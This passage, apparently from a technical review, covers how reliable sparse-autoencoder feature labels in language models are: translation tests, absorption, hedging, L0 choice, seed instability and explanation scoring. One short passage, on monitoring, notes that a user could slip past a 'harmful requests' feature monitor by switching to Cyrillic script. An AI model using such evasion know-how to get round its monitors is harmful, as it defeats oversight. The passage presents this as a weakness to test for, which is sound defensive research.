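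Karne took 300 sentences from FLORES+, a collection of professional translations, with about 100 each from news, instructional and travel texts. Each sentence appears in English, Russian, and Serbian in both Cyrillic and Latin script. Each of these four versions is accompanied by a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence of similar length in the same language and script, which makes 3,600 texts in total. Karne ran them through Gemma-3-27B and its public SAEs, which have 16,384 features per layer, and counted a feature as firing if it was active on the last token.

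The first question was whether translations activate the same features at all. For two texts with sets of active features F and G, the overlap is

J = (features in both F and G) / (features in F or G)

The overlap between an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it averaged 0.39, compared with 0.13 for an unrelated Russian sentence. If each text has 20 active features, that is about 11 shared features for the paraphrase and five for the unrelated sentence. In the lower-middle layers the overlap reached 0.57. Many features therefore respond to something that stays the same when the language, script and wording all change. It may be the meaning of the sentence, or only its topic.

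To test labels, Karne selected features that fired on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase of a sentence. The labels came from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes feature explanations, which had them for four layers. Another language model then removed labels about surface form, such as "Cyrillic characters". The table gives the percentage of feature-sentence pairs in which the feature failed to fire on another version of the sentence.

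| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian Latin | Serbian Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8 | 16.6 | 20.8 | 21.3 |
| 31 | 9.2 | 13.7 | 20.4 | 22.6 |
| 40 | 9.1 | 15.6 | 22.2 | 25.9 |
| 53 | 7.3 | 15.4 | 25.6 | 34.6 |

At layer 53, features missed an average of 30.1% of the Serbian sentences, about four times the rate for English paraphrases. They missed sentences in Cyrillic script 1.35 times as often as those in Latin script (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 1.48), although at layer 16 the miss rates for the two scripts didn't differ measurably. The features did not fire on 77–96% of unrelated sentences, so they weren't firing on everything. Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-1B showed the same ordering. At the deepest layer tested in the 1B model, features missed 53.8% of Serbian sentences and 5.9% of English paraphrases.

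Karne warns that the gaps between languages are upper bounds. The test included a feature only if it fired on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase, so the English and Russian columns cover rewordings of texts on which it had already fired. This selection favours English and Russian over Serbian. It doesn't affect the comparison between the scripts, because neither script was used to select features, so the factor of 1.35 is the more trustworthy of the two headline figures.

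A miss in this table also doesn't always mean that the feature failed to detect the concept. Karne inspected 60 misses by hand. The label fitted the feature's strongest examples at least partly in 92% of them, but the labelled concept was at least partly present in the missed sentence in only 58%. One feature labelled "emergency preparedness" had fired on the English and Russian versions of a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands. That sentence doesn't match the label, so the label gives no reason to expect the feature to fire on the Serbian version. The check had one annotator, who could see which script each miss came from, but it is enough to show that we can't read the miss rates as one minus sensitivity.

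Counting only the last token adds more uncertainty. A "musical instruments" feature may have fired on an earlier word of the Serbian sentence, where a monitor that checks every token would have detected it. Translation also changes word order, including which words come just before the end.

Karne suggests that features work best on the forms of text that the model saw most often in training. In recent snapshots of Common Crawl, a large web archive, English makes up 40–45% of pages, Russian 6–7%, and Serbian under 0.3%. The miss rates follow that order, but three languages are too few to establish the cause. Serbian text also takes about 15% more tokens in Cyrillic than in Latin script. Karne found that this difference explains only 3% of the variation in how many features the two scripts share, but didn't report the same check for missed labels.

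The gap grows with depth, which fits what Andrylie and colleagues found in Llama 3.2 1B. The features they identified as specific to one language sit mostly in the middle and late layers, while features shared by nine or more of their 15 languages sit in the early and middle layers. Labels can hide that a feature is specific to one language. For example, the explanation of one English-specific feature is about "conversational and narrative fragments" and never mentions English.

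### Building a paraphrase or translation test

A paraphrase must first of all keep the concept, and a person has to check that it does. In the reasoning experiments of Ma and colleagues, one machine-written paraphrase had lost the reasoning altogether. Karne's procedure is a good model. The prompt forbids changes to hedges and to the strength of claims. Native speakers then judge whether each paraphrase keeps the meaning and, separately, whether it reads naturally. For meaning, they are told to look for errors such as a flipped negation. All the paraphrases had already passed an automatic similarity filter, yet the native speakers corrected 88 of the 300 Serbian ones, 74 of them at least partly for meaning. Most corrections changed only a few words, but a single wrong word can reverse a claim.

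The paraphrase also has to change the suspected cue. Karne's prompt keeps names, numbers and technical terms unchanged. This helps preserve meaning, but it also lets a feature that responds to a technical term pass the English test. Anyone who suspects a particular word should check that the paraphrases don't contain it.

The texts also need to be similar in length. Karne allowed paraphrases to differ from the original by up to 30% in word count, and unrelated sentences by up to three words. Texts in different scripts can't be matched in both word count and token count, so the researcher should match their content and report the token counts.

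Without unrelated sentences, a high rate of firing on paraphrases means little, since a feature that is always on will never miss one. *Invariant Features in Language Models* (2026) builds this into its definition, under which an invariant feature stays stable under paraphrase and still separates different meanings. The simplest measure is a difference:

gap = (share of paraphrases that activate the feature) − (share of unrelated sentences that do)

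The gap is about 87 points (92.7% − 5.5%) for the English texts at layer 53 in Karne's study, and about 24 points (69.0% − 45.2%) for the rare GPT-2 features before the repair.

The researcher should fix the firing threshold before seeing the results, because afterwards it will be tempting to adjust it until the feature passes. The threshold should match the intended use. Karne counts any activation above zero as firing, while Ma and colleagues count a miss only when the activation is below a twentieth of the feature's maximum. If that maximum is 600 and a paraphrase reduces the activation from 500 to 40, this isn't a miss under either rule, but a monitor that raises an alarm at 100 would not detect the paraphrase. The researcher should also decide in advance whether to use the activation at the last token or the highest activation anywhere in the text.

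For a monitor, paraphrases of activating texts aren't enough, because they only cover kinds of text that the feature has already responded to. People should collect texts that contain the concept without looking at the feature, then translate them into every language that the monitor will meet. Testing on sentences that weren't used to select the feature also removes the advantage that English and Russian had in Karne's study. The sample has to be fairly large, because a feature that misses none of 100 independent texts could still have a true miss rate of about 3%.

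### When a failure refutes the label

The meaning of a failed check depends on what the feature responds to instead. In the invented "wait" example, that one word predicts both the misses and the false positives, so "reasoning" is the wrong label.

A feature at layer 53 in Karne's study was labelled "political leaders". It fired on a sentence about a leader named Hu in English, Russian and Serbian in Latin script, but not in Serbian Cyrillic. One sentence is weak evidence, but if the feature also fired on reworded texts about politicians in the first three forms, and rarely on anything else, the label would name the right concept but overstate where the feature fires, and adding "unreliable in Serbian Cyrillic" would correct it.

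Sometimes a feature misses half of the paraphrases with no apparent pattern. If it still fires almost only on the concept, the label remains useful for interpreting its activations, but a lack of activation is weak evidence that the concept is absent. A miss doesn't count against the label if the paraphrase dropped the concept, or if the label names a particular word that the paraphrase removed.

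For a monitor, a label that is too broad can be as bad as a wrong one. If a "harmful requests" feature doesn't fire on Cyrillic text, a user could get past the monitor by switching alphabets. Karne points out that a more general feature may fire when a specific one doesn't, so the model may still represent the content. Monitoring several features together might therefore catch what one misses, but the group would need its own test, including on the unrelated sentences, because each added feature brings its own false alarms.

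## How the dictionary mixes correlated concepts

Misses with no apparent pattern can come from the way an SAE learns. The training loss rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features. When two concepts often occur together, the SAE can sometimes lower that loss with features that don't match either concept exactly. A short label for such a feature will be slightly wrong, and an accurate one would have to list exceptions or describe how the feature mixes the concepts.

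### Absorption

Feature absorption happens when one concept implies another. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) uses the example of the word "short", which starts with S. An SAE with one feature for each concept would activate both features on "short". It can activate only one by building the "starts with S" direction into the "short" feature and leaving the general "starts with S" feature off.

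Let f₁ be the direction for "starts with S" and f₂ the direction for the word "short", both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. The model's activation is f₁ + f₂ on "short" and f₁ on other words that start with S.

| | Separate features | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder direction of the general feature | f₁ | f₁ |
| Decoder direction of the "short" feature | f₂ | f₁ + f₂ |
| Active features on "short" | 2 | 1 |
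| Active features on other S words | 1 | 1 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

Suppose "short" makes up 5% of the data and other S words make up 20%. Separate features give an average of 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.30 active features per word, while absorption gives 0.25. Since both reconstruct every word exactly, a sparsity penalty favours absorption. In a TopK SAE, absorption frees a slot for another feature. Chanin and colleagues trained a small SAE on artificial data with these frequencies. It learned separate features when the concepts occurred independently, but showed absorption when one concept implied the other.

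The dictionary can mix two concepts even when the specific one doesn't always imply the general one. In another test, the specific concept occurred without the general one 5% of the time. When both were present, the general feature still fired, but at 0.67 instead of 1.00. A weaker activation therefore doesn't always mean that the text contains less of the concept.

In an SAE with 16,000 features at layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, feature 6510 looks like a detector for words that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its firings that are correct with the share of S words it finds, is 0.81. It doesn't fire on "short", although the model can spell the word and a linear probe recognises its first letter. Feature 1085, which fires on variants of "short", is active instead. Its decoder direction has a cosine of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of feature 6510's, but it fires about five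 times as strongly, so it adds about as much "starts with S" to the reconstruction.

Ablating feature 1085 had a much larger effect on the model's answer about the first letter than ablating any other feature. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the probe direction from feature 1085 before ablating it. The label "the word 'short'" correctly describes when this feature fires but leaves out part of what it contributes.

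To measure how often this happens, the researchers look for words whose first letter the probe gets right but on which no first-letter feature fires. They count a word as absorbed if ablating one other feature has by far the largest effect on the model's answer and that feature points at least slightly in the probe's direction. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number the probe gets right. Every SAE they tested showed absorption, including hundreds of public ones, and rates were higher in wider and sparser SAEs. The rate understates absorption because it leaves out words for which several features together absorb the first letter or the first-letter feature still fires weakly.

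Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured absorption with a standard benchmark. For two ReLU SAEs with 16,384 features, trained on 500 million tokens of activations from Gemma-2-2B, average absorption was 5.3% and 5.8%. These SAEs have about 1,300 and 900 active features per token, so typical SAEs, which are much sparser, probably have higher rates. More training data didn't reduce absorption, since the same designs trained on 5 million tokens had rates of 4.1% and 5.0%. Chanin and colleagues found that absorption varies widely between letters, so a particular feature can have large gaps even when the average is low.

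### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

A narrower dictionary reduces absorption but creates another problem, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call hedging. In *Feature Hedging*, they trained an SAE with a single feature on data with two concepts. The feature learned the first concept and, in most cases, some of the second.

Without a feature for the second concept, the SAE minimises its squared error by adding the average amount of that concept. The bias b supplies the average for inputs on which the feature is off. When the feature is on, it adds the difference between the average for those inputs and the amount already in b. If the feature responded only to the first concept, the amounts that minimise the error would be as follows.

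| Relation between the concepts | Frequency of the second when the first is absent | Frequency of the second when the first is present | Amount the feature should add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Second occurs only with the first | 0 | 0.2 | +0.2 |
| Positively correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | +0.1 |
| Negatively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

In the experiments, the mixture had the sign given in the last column. In the second case, the feature contained about a quarter as much of the second concept as of the first, slightly more than calculated. A strong sparsity penalty prevented the mixing when the correlation was positive, but not when it was negative or when the second concept occurred only with the first. An SAE with two features learned both correlated concepts correctly.

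To look for hedging in language-model SAEs, the researchers added 64 features to a trained SAE and continued training it alongside an unextended copy. If an old feature's decoder direction included part of a concept that now has its own feature, the old direction should lose that part. The hedging degree is how much the old features' directions differ between the two SAEs along the new features' directions, on average, minus how much they differ along random directions. On Gemma-2-2B, it was much higher for SAEs with 4,096 features or fewer than for larger ones, but it was still above zero at 65,536 features.

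In one experiment, a single feature was added to an SAE with 8,192 features. The new feature fired on links to CSS stylesheets. The old feature that lost the most in response fired on "rel", an HTML attribute that often appears in such links. The old feature had probably contained part of the stylesheet concept, so a label that mentioned only "rel" would have been incomplete.

### Too few active features

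Even an SAE with a feature for every concept can mix concepts if too few features are active at once. *Sparse but Wrong* demonstrates this on artificial data with five concepts, each present in 40% of inputs. The true L0, the average number of concepts present, is therefore 5 × 0.4 = 2. The first concept is correlated with each of the other four, which are not correlated with each other.

A BatchTopK SAE trained at an L0 of 2 learned all five concepts. A second SAE, trained at an L0 of 1.8, started from the correct solution but moved away from it during training, so its errors can't be due to an unlucky start. When the correlations were +0.4, the features for the other four concepts took on a positive component of the first concept. When they were −0.4, the component was negative, and without correlation there was no mixing.

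The reason is easier to see in a smaller example from the same paper. One concept occurs alone in 40% of inputs, both concepts occur together in another 40%, and the remaining 20% contain neither. Only one feature can be active at a time. If it points along f₁, it reconstructs the first group perfectly but misses f₂ entirely in the second:

0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4

If it instead points along 0.6 f₁ + 0.4 f₂, rescaled to length 1, it makes a small error in both groups:

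0.4 × 0.308 + 0.4 × 0.077 = 0.154

The mixed feature is never exactly right, but its total squared error is much lower.

The same happened with 50 concepts and a true L0 of 11. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a reconstruction error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary had an error of 4.88 with the same number of active features, so choosing the one with the lower error would have meant rejecting the correct dictionary. When L0 was too low, every feature mixed concepts. An L0 of 18, which was too high, also caused mixing but left many features correct.

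*Sparse but Wrong* also proves that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum of the error. The proof only covers SAEs without a bias, and as derived it only gives positive mixing, so it doesn't explain why the component is negative for negatively correlated concepts or why uncorrelated concepts didn't mix. The calculation for hedging probably explains both, since a bias can supply the average amount of a missing concept. Negative mixing could produce odd features, such as the paper's example of a "French poetry" feature that has a negative component of "Harry Potter" because the two rarely occur together.

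Hedging in a narrow dictionary produces the same kind of mixture, but the remedy is to add features, whereas the remedy for too low an L0 is to let more features be active at once. An SAE can have both problems. When an SAE had only 25 features for the 50 concepts, mixing was mildest near an L0 of 7.6, the true L0 of the 25 most frequent concepts, but some mixing remained because the dictionary was too narrow.

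### Finding a wrong L0

Features that share a component of the same concept have more similar decoder directions. If features i and j contain amounts γᵢ and γⱼ of a shared concept and are otherwise at right angles, the cosine between them is γᵢγⱼ. *Sparse but Wrong* therefore averages the size of the cosine over all pairs of the m features:

c_dec = [2 / (m(m − 1))] × Σ |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)|, summed over all pairs i < j

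Here dᵢ is the decoder direction of feature i. The researcher trains SAEs at several values of L0 and compares their c_dec. On the artificial data, c_dec was lowest at the true L0. In SAEs with 32,768 features for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, c_dec rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Small groups of features also performed best at an L0 near 200 on a benchmark of more than 100 classification tasks. Most of the public SAEs surveyed in the paper have an L0 below 100, which would mean that mixing is common in the features people label.

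Nobody knows the true L0 of a real model, so the main evidence for 200 is that these two measures agree. In *A is for Absorption*, however, first-letter features had the highest F1 scores at a lower L0, 25–50 in the first half of Gemma-2-2B's layers and 50–100 in the second half, and the best value differed between letters. Perhaps no single L0 suits every feature. *Sparse but Wrong* also finds signs of this, since some features seem cleaner at an L0 of 750 than at 200 while others are more mixed.

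The paper recommends c_dec mainly for ruling out values that are clearly wrong, especially ones that are too low. Because c_dec is an average over the whole dictionary, a good c_dec score doesn't show that any particular feature is free of mixing.

### Splitting

A wider SAE may divide one concept among several features. This is called feature splitting. At layer 0 of Gemma-2-2B, for example, one feature fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens that start with a capital "L". The label "starts with L" is too broad for either feature, but it is easy to correct.

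Chanin and colleagues detect splitting with a classifier that uses only a few SAE features. They start with the best single feature and add others one at a time. If adding a feature raises the F1 score by more than 0.03, they count that feature as part of the same concept. For "L", the second feature raised F1 by about 0.08, while later additions raised it by less than 0.01.

Other splits have no clear boundary. A broad feature for mathematics may split into features for algebra and geometry, but a text on coordinate geometry could belong with either. In the extreme case, absorption, the words that the general feature covers depend on which words happen to have their own features. "Starts with S" might then be a good label for a group of features, even though it is inaccurate for each one.

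### Features that change with the seed

An SAE's initial weights are random and depend on a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in this seed. For SAEs with 131,000 features on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. TopK SAEs were less stable across seeds than ReLU SAEs, even at the same sparsity. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of breaking down activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

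The overlap between runs depends on how a match is defined and how long the SAEs are trained, so the 30% isn't a constant of language models. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) counts a feature as matched if its decoder direction has a cosine similarity above 0.9 with that of any feature from the other run. For SAEs with 16,384 features, the overlap between runs with different seeds rose during training and reached 19.8% after about 200 million activations. SAEs with 2,048 features reached 30.7% after about half as many activations. SAEs trained repeatedly on the same 12,288 activations had almost no overlap.

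Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on less data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. They paired the features one to one to maximize total similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. A feature has a counterpart if it gets the same partner both times, and it counts as shared if both cosine similarities are also above 0.7. The table shows the results for Gemma-2-2B.

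| SAE and training tokens | Has a counterpart | Shared |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| ReLU, 25 million | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| ReLU, 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |
| BatchTopK, 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK, 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| BatchTopK, 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

A counterpart is weak evidence for a feature's label. In an example from Ghosh and colleagues, a feature for medical topics has a counterpart for mathematical expressions and code, with an average cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6. In a pair with an average above 0.8, both features fire on comparative adjectives and adverbs.

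After 25–50 million tokens, reconstruction was close to the reference's, but most features still had no strict match. So a good reconstruction score doesn't show that a longer training run would produce the same features. Automatic explanation scores also didn't rise consistently with more data.

These figures don't measure agreement between seeds, which may be lower. In two of the three published examples, the paired features have the same index number in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely unless the runs started from the same random weights. Shared starting weights can matter even after long training. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* reports that two runs with the same starting weights but a different data order still overlapped by 30.0%, compared with 19.8% for different seeds.

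Features that change between seeds may reflect structure the SAEs share rather than noise. Suppose one SAE has two features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another has (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both pairs span the same plane, but each feature in one SAE is an equal mixture of the two in the other. The cosines between the two SAEs' features all have an absolute value of about 0.71, so the features would match at a threshold of 0.7 but not at 0.9. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) finds that such mixing is the main source of instability, and that the space spanned by the unstable features in one SAE closely approximates the corresponding space in others. A label for one direction in such a space may describe a combination that another training run would divide differently.

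If a feature recurs across seeds, that is evidence that it doesn't depend on the starting weights, which is useful to know before spending time on its label. But recurrence doesn't validate the label. The runs share the same model, data and loss, so any error that lowers the loss is likely to recur. If the "wait" feature from the earlier example appeared in ten SAEs, it would still be a detector for the word "wait" in all ten. An SAE that starts from the correct dictionary can also move towards a mixed one, so a mixture may be more stable than the concepts it combines. A feature with no match in other runs could still have a correct label, since it could fire on exactly the texts the label describes.

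### Checks and remedies

| Fault | Visible sign | Check | Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption | A general feature misses words that have their own features | Compare its misses with a supervised probe for the concept | Matryoshka SAE or higher L0 | More hedging, or more false positives |
| Hedging | The decoder direction contains part of a related concept | Add features, continue training and see whether the direction changes | Wider dictionary | More absorption |
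| L0 too low | Many decoder directions resemble each other | Compare c_dec and probing results at several L0 values | Retrain at a higher L0 | Several training runs, and mixing again if L0 is too high |
| Splitting | Neighbouring features have similar labels | Add features to a classifier one at a time | Label the group | No single feature covers the concept |
| Seed instability | No close match in a second SAE | Match encoder and decoder directions across seeds | More training data, or analysis of the shared space | More computation, and no evidence about meaning |

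A new SAE with a higher L0 should start from fresh weights. In the test with 50 concepts, SAEs whose L0 rose from 2 to the correct value of 11 during training kept many of the wrong features, while those whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 learned the right ones.

The main design intended to prevent absorption is the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls. It arranges the features in nested groups, such as the first 128, the first 512 and so on. Each group has to reconstruct the activation without the features outside it:

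L = Σ over groups g of β_g (‖h − ĥ_g‖² + λ Ω(z_g))

Here ĥ_g is the reconstruction from group g, z_g contains that group's feature activations, and every weight β_g is 1 in the standard version. Suppose the smallest group contains a "starts with S" feature but not a "short" feature. If the "starts with S" feature stays off on the word "short", the group's reconstruction is missing the information about the first letter, which increases the loss. But a small group is a narrow dictionary, so its features hedge more.

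Absorption subtracts part of the specific concept from the general feature's encoder, while hedging adds it. *Feature Hedging* proposes to balance these two errors by giving smaller groups less weight. In artificial data with one general and three specific concepts, a weight of 0.25 on the inner group made the errors almost cancel out.

The researchers then trained SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with five groups of features, ranging in size from 128 to 32,768. Giving each group about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one worked better than both the standard Matryoshka design and an ordinary SAE on several tests, including one that measures how well single features identify a concept. Higher weights on the small groups worked better on a test of removing spurious correlations, and the researchers couldn't explain why. They also show that one set of weights can't always correct every feature, so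 labels from a balanced SAE still need checking.

Someone who can't retrain an SAE can still check one feature for absorption. The first step is to train a probe on labelled texts and use separate texts to find cases where the probe detects the concept but the feature is silent. For each feature i that is active on such a text, the researcher calculates its share of the probe's signal:

share of feature i = zᵢ (dᵢ · p) / (h · p)

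Here p is the probe direction and zᵢ is the feature's activation. *A is for Absorption* suggests this calculation for later layers, where ablation at the original word no longer works because attention has already moved the information elsewhere. If one specific feature supplies most of the signal on each missed text, absorption is the likely cause. If many features supply a little each, or most of the signal is in the reconstruction error, the miss isn't a clear case of absorption.

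Comparing the encoder and decoder directions can also help distinguish absorption from hedging. In the simple models, absorption leaves the general feature's decoder unchanged but adds a negative component of the specific concept to its encoder, while hedging changes both by similar amounts. An asymmetry can have other causes, so it is evidence of absorption but not proof. The probe also needs the same checks for word and format cues as the feature, because a probe that follows a cue can make a correct feature appear to have gaps.

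## Scoring an explanation against negative examples

The checks above take a researcher's time for every feature, and most start from a cue that someone already suspects. For a dictionary with tens of thousands of features, researchers rely on automatic scores, which measure how well a scorer can predict a feature's activations from its explanation. The value of such a score depends heavily on the negatives, the test texts or tokens on which the feature is inactive.

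Here the scorer's predictions are being tested, so a false positive is a text on which the scorer predicts that the feature will fire, but the feature doesn't fire. If the scorer correctly identified the concept in that text, the text is also a false negative for the feature.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Simulation requires the most detailed prediction, an activation strength for every token. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe a three-step version in *SAGE*.

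1. The scorer reads the explanation and a held-out text, and rates each token from 0 to 10.
2. A program averages the possible ratings, weighted by the probability that the scorer gives each one. If a rating of 0 has a probability of 0.5, a 5 has 0.3 and a 10 has 0.2, the prediction is 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.5.
3. The program correlates the predictions with the real activations across the tokens of the text, then averages the correlations over all the texts.

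The correlation between predicted and actual activations is high when an explanation picks out the right tokens and ranks their strengths correctly. It doesn't depend on the overall level, so predictions of 0, 0, 1, 0 match activations of 0, 0, 50, 0 perfectly. A more serious problem is that the correlation is undefined for a text on which the feature never fires, because the activations don't vary. A score averaged over texts can therefore use only texts that activate the feature, so it doesn't penalize an explanation for wrongly predicting that the feature fires on millions of other texts.

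In detection, the scorer only judges whether each text activates the feature, and the score is usually the share of activating and non-activating texts it classifies correctly. This tests whether the explanation names the right kind of text, but not whether it identifies the token that activates the feature. The label "baseball" would score about as well for a feature that fires on full stops in baseball reports as for one that fires on team names.

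Fuzzing tests whether an explanation identifies the right tokens. The scorer receives texts with some tokens marked and classifies the marks as correct or incorrect. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which every text activates the feature and the incorrect marks fall on random tokens where the feature is inactive. This version doesn't test whether the explanation captures the context the feature needs. Suppose a feature fires on "stop" only after "don't", and its label is "the word 'stop'". In almost every test text, a marked "stop" is correct and any other marked word is incorrect, so the label gets a nearly perfect score. The test never includes a sentence about a bus stop, because the feature is inactive there.

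Detection and fuzzing miss different things, so Kim and colleagues read high detection with low fuzzing as a sign that the explanation captures the context but not the tokens. They also compute an embedding score, which needs no scorer. They convert the explanation and the texts into vectors and check whether the activating texts lie closer to the explanation than the other texts do. This mostly measures shared subject matter, so a correct label such as "the second comma in a list" would probably score poorly.

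Detection and fuzzing are also cheap because the scorer doesn't have to rate every token. EleutherAI, the research group behind the usual pipeline, estimated that explaining and scoring 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

In 2023, Bills and others at OpenAI introduced and scored automatic explanations for the neurons of GPT-2. Huang, Geiger and others published a stricter assessment of such explanations the same year. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) summarises their result as showing that a high explanation score doesn't necessarily predict what happens when someone intervenes on the neuron. Later critics have focused on the negative examples, which can make a score inaccurate even as a measure of when the feature fires.

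### Random and hard negatives

Suppose a feature fires only on the word "hereby". Its strongest examples all come from contracts, so the explainer labels it "formal writing". Using invented figures, say the scorer accepts 98% of the activating excerpts as formal. If 5% of random web text is formal, it also correctly rejects 95% of random negatives, and its balanced accuracy, the average of those two percentages, is 96.5%. If the negatives are instead formal excerpts without "hereby", the scorer wrongly accepts nearly all of them, and balanced accuracy falls to about 50%.

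| Explanation | Activating texts sorted correctly | Silent texts sorted correctly | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Formal writing", random negatives | 98% | 95% | 96.5% |
| "Formal writing", formal negatives | 98% | 2% | 50% |
| "The word 'hereby'", either kind | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With random negatives, the wrong explanation scores within 3.5 points of the right one. Similarly, for the earlier "wait" feature, the label "reasoning" gets a balanced accuracy of 94% when the negatives are a random sample of texts that don't activate the feature, but 49% when every negative is a reasoning text without "wait".

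Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi use negative examples that closely resemble the activating sentences but don't activate the feature. They report that this exposes biases in existing methods. McCann calls the problem they formalised a recall bias, meaning that an explanation's detection score rises when it covers the activating texts and barely falls when it also covers others.

They also change the explanations themselves, using a structured format that divides each one into components and a tree-based explainer that refines it over several rounds. Both changes improved explanation quality in their tests. Components also let a researcher choose negatives for each part of an explanation. If the explanation is "the word 'hereby'" plus "in contracts", contracts without the word test the first component, and a comic novel containing the word tests the second.

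The researcher should collect negatives that share the topic of the activating examples as well as negatives that share a word with them. The first kind reveals that an explanation left out a word, as with "formal writing", and the second that it left out the context, as with "stop". A search by similarity of meaning isn't enough, because it will find many passages from contracts but few that mention bus stops.

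Hard negatives vary in difficulty from feature to feature, so two features with scores of 0.7 may not have equally good explanations. Some hard negatives will also be near misses on which the feature almost fired, and we can't expect a sensible explanation to predict that it didn't.

A very low score may also come from a fault in the test. *How a failed experiment broke (and fixed) my view on feature labels*, a forum post, reports average detection and fuzzing scores near chance for labels from three different methods. Such scores could be due to the labels, the features or the scorer. Including a few features with an obvious trigger, such as a single rare word, helps to distinguish these causes, because a working scorer should do well on those features.

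### From balanced accuracy to ordinary text

A typical test contains about as many texts that activate the feature as texts that don't, but in ordinary text most features are almost always silent. Suppose a feature fires on 0.1% of tokens, and the scorer's predictions catch 90% of the firings and wrongly flag 5% of the other tokens. The balanced accuracy is 92.5%. In a million tokens, however, the scorer would correctly flag 900 of the 1,000 firings and wrongly flag 49,950 other tokens, so only about 1.8% of its flags would be correct.

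| | Feature fires | Feature silent |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer predicts firing | 900 | 49,950 |
| Scorer predicts silence | 100 | 949,050 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 |

The scorer flags 50,850 tokens, and only 900 of them are real firings. The precision of its predictions, the share of flagged tokens on which the feature fires, is therefore 1.8%. In a balanced test with 1,000 tokens of each kind, the same scorer would flag 900 correctly and 50 wrongly, which is a precision of 95%. The general formula is

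precision = p r / [p r + (1 − p) f]

Here p is the share of tokens on which the feature fires, r is the share of those tokens that the scorer correctly flags, and f is the share of the other tokens that it wrongly flags.

For half of the flagged tokens to be real firings, f would have to fall from 5% to 0.09%, or about one silent token in 1,100. Small tests can't measure a rate that low. As with miss rates, finding no mistakes in 100 texts is still compatible with a true rate of about 3%, and precision would then also be about 3%. Even finding none in 1,000 random negatives would be compatible with a rate of 0.3% and a precision of 23%.

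Hard negatives can help to estimate this figure, but they can't supply it alone because they deliberately over-represent difficult cases. In the "hereby" example, formal excerpts without the word make up about 5% of ordinary text, and the scorer wrongly accepts 98% of them, so they contribute about 4.9 percentage points to f. A researcher can add up the contributions of several such groups and use random negatives to estimate the rest.

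Even with a precision of 1.8%, the explanation still helps someone who is interpreting an activation, because it fits 90% of the time when the feature fires. But it can't be used to predict where the feature will fire. Someone who wants to use the feature as an alarm has to worry about the opposite error, where the feature fires but the explanation doesn't fit. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, another forum post, notes that a "code error" feature fires on many things that aren't code errors. Shutting down a model whenever that feature fired would cause too many false alarms, and a higher threshold would miss some real errors.

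### One explanation for many features

Even an accurate explanation may fit other features equally well. McCann calls this descriptive collision and measures it in 722 features of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M that human experts had labeled. The experts used only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features share a label with at least one other feature. The most common label, "plural nouns", describes 101 features.

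McCann also expresses the problem in bits. Identifying one of 722 features takes log₂ 722 ≈ 9.5 bits, and a label supplies 6.65 of them on average. The remaining 2.85 bits equal a choice among about seven features (2^2.85 ≈ 7.2).

These figures probably overstate the problem for anyone working with one dictionary. They pool two models, and the "plural nouns" features are spread over 18 layers, so a reader who knows the model and layer has far fewer candidates. Many of the most common labels also concern singular and plural forms, a narrow subject in which repeats are likely. But the experts' notes show that some features with the same label do differ. They describe various "plural nouns" features as active in algebra, in scientific contexts or in several languages, and one note ends "not sure if spurious", a doubt that the short label leaves out.

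Ordinary detection can't expose collision because it tests one feature at a time. If two features fire on nearly the same texts and have the same label, they get nearly the same score. McCann proposes a discrimination score that compares such features directly.

1. For a feature f, find the k other features that fire on the most similar sets of texts.
2. For each such feature g, draw m pairs of texts. One text in each pair activates f but not g, and the other activates g but not f.
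3. Give the scorer the explanation of f, and ask how likely each text is to activate the feature.
4. Count the share of pairs in which the text that activates f gets the higher probability.

An explanation that fits f and g equally well scores about 0.5. McCann suggests eight neighbours and four pairs for each, but hasn't run the test. With only 32 pairs, an explanation that doesn't discriminate between them could easily score anywhere from 0.33 to 0.67, so the test may need more pairs to be useful for single features. McCann also suggests dividing the detection score by the number of features with the same label, which takes almost no extra computation. But this counts only labels with identical wording, so changing "plural nouns" to "nouns in the plural" would restore the full score.

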